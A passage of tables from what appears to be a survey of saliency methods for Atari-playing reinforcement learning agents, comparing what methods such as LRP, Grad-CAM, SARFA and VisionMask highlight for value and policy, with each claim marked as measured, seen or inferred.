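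| VisionMask | Choice of each action | None | Pixel | The agent's gradients during training | One pass through a trained explainer |

In the second table, "measured" means a count over many frames, "seen" means an observation from selected frames, and "inferred" means that the claim follows from the formula but still needs testing.

| Method | Typical highlights for value | Typical highlights for policy |
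|---|---|---|
| Jacobian saliency | Score, road and horizon in Enduro (seen) | The car just ahead in Enduro (seen) |
| Grad-CAM | Only what raises the estimate (inferred) | The ball in Pong, for a less trained agent (seen) |
| LRP | Ball, paddle and tunnel in Breakout, from an action value that also includes the choice (measured) | Ball and paddle in Breakout, starting from the centred advantage (inferred) |
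| Blur saliency | The tunnel in Breakout, according to Greydanus and colleagues (seen) | Ball and paddle in Breakout, from the same agent (seen) |
| Plain occlusion | Objects that raise or lower the action value (inferred) | The same objects, unless the score subtracts the mean change (inferred) |
| Object saliency | Dots positive and dangerous ghosts negative in Ms. Pac-Man (inferred) | The score display in Amidar (seen; changing the display reduced the reward) |
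| SARFA | Nothing that affects all actions equally (inferred) | Features of Ms. Pac-Man other than the score display (seen) |
| VisionMask | No value map | The oxygen bar in Seaquest before a dive (seen; erasing half the bar changed the move) |
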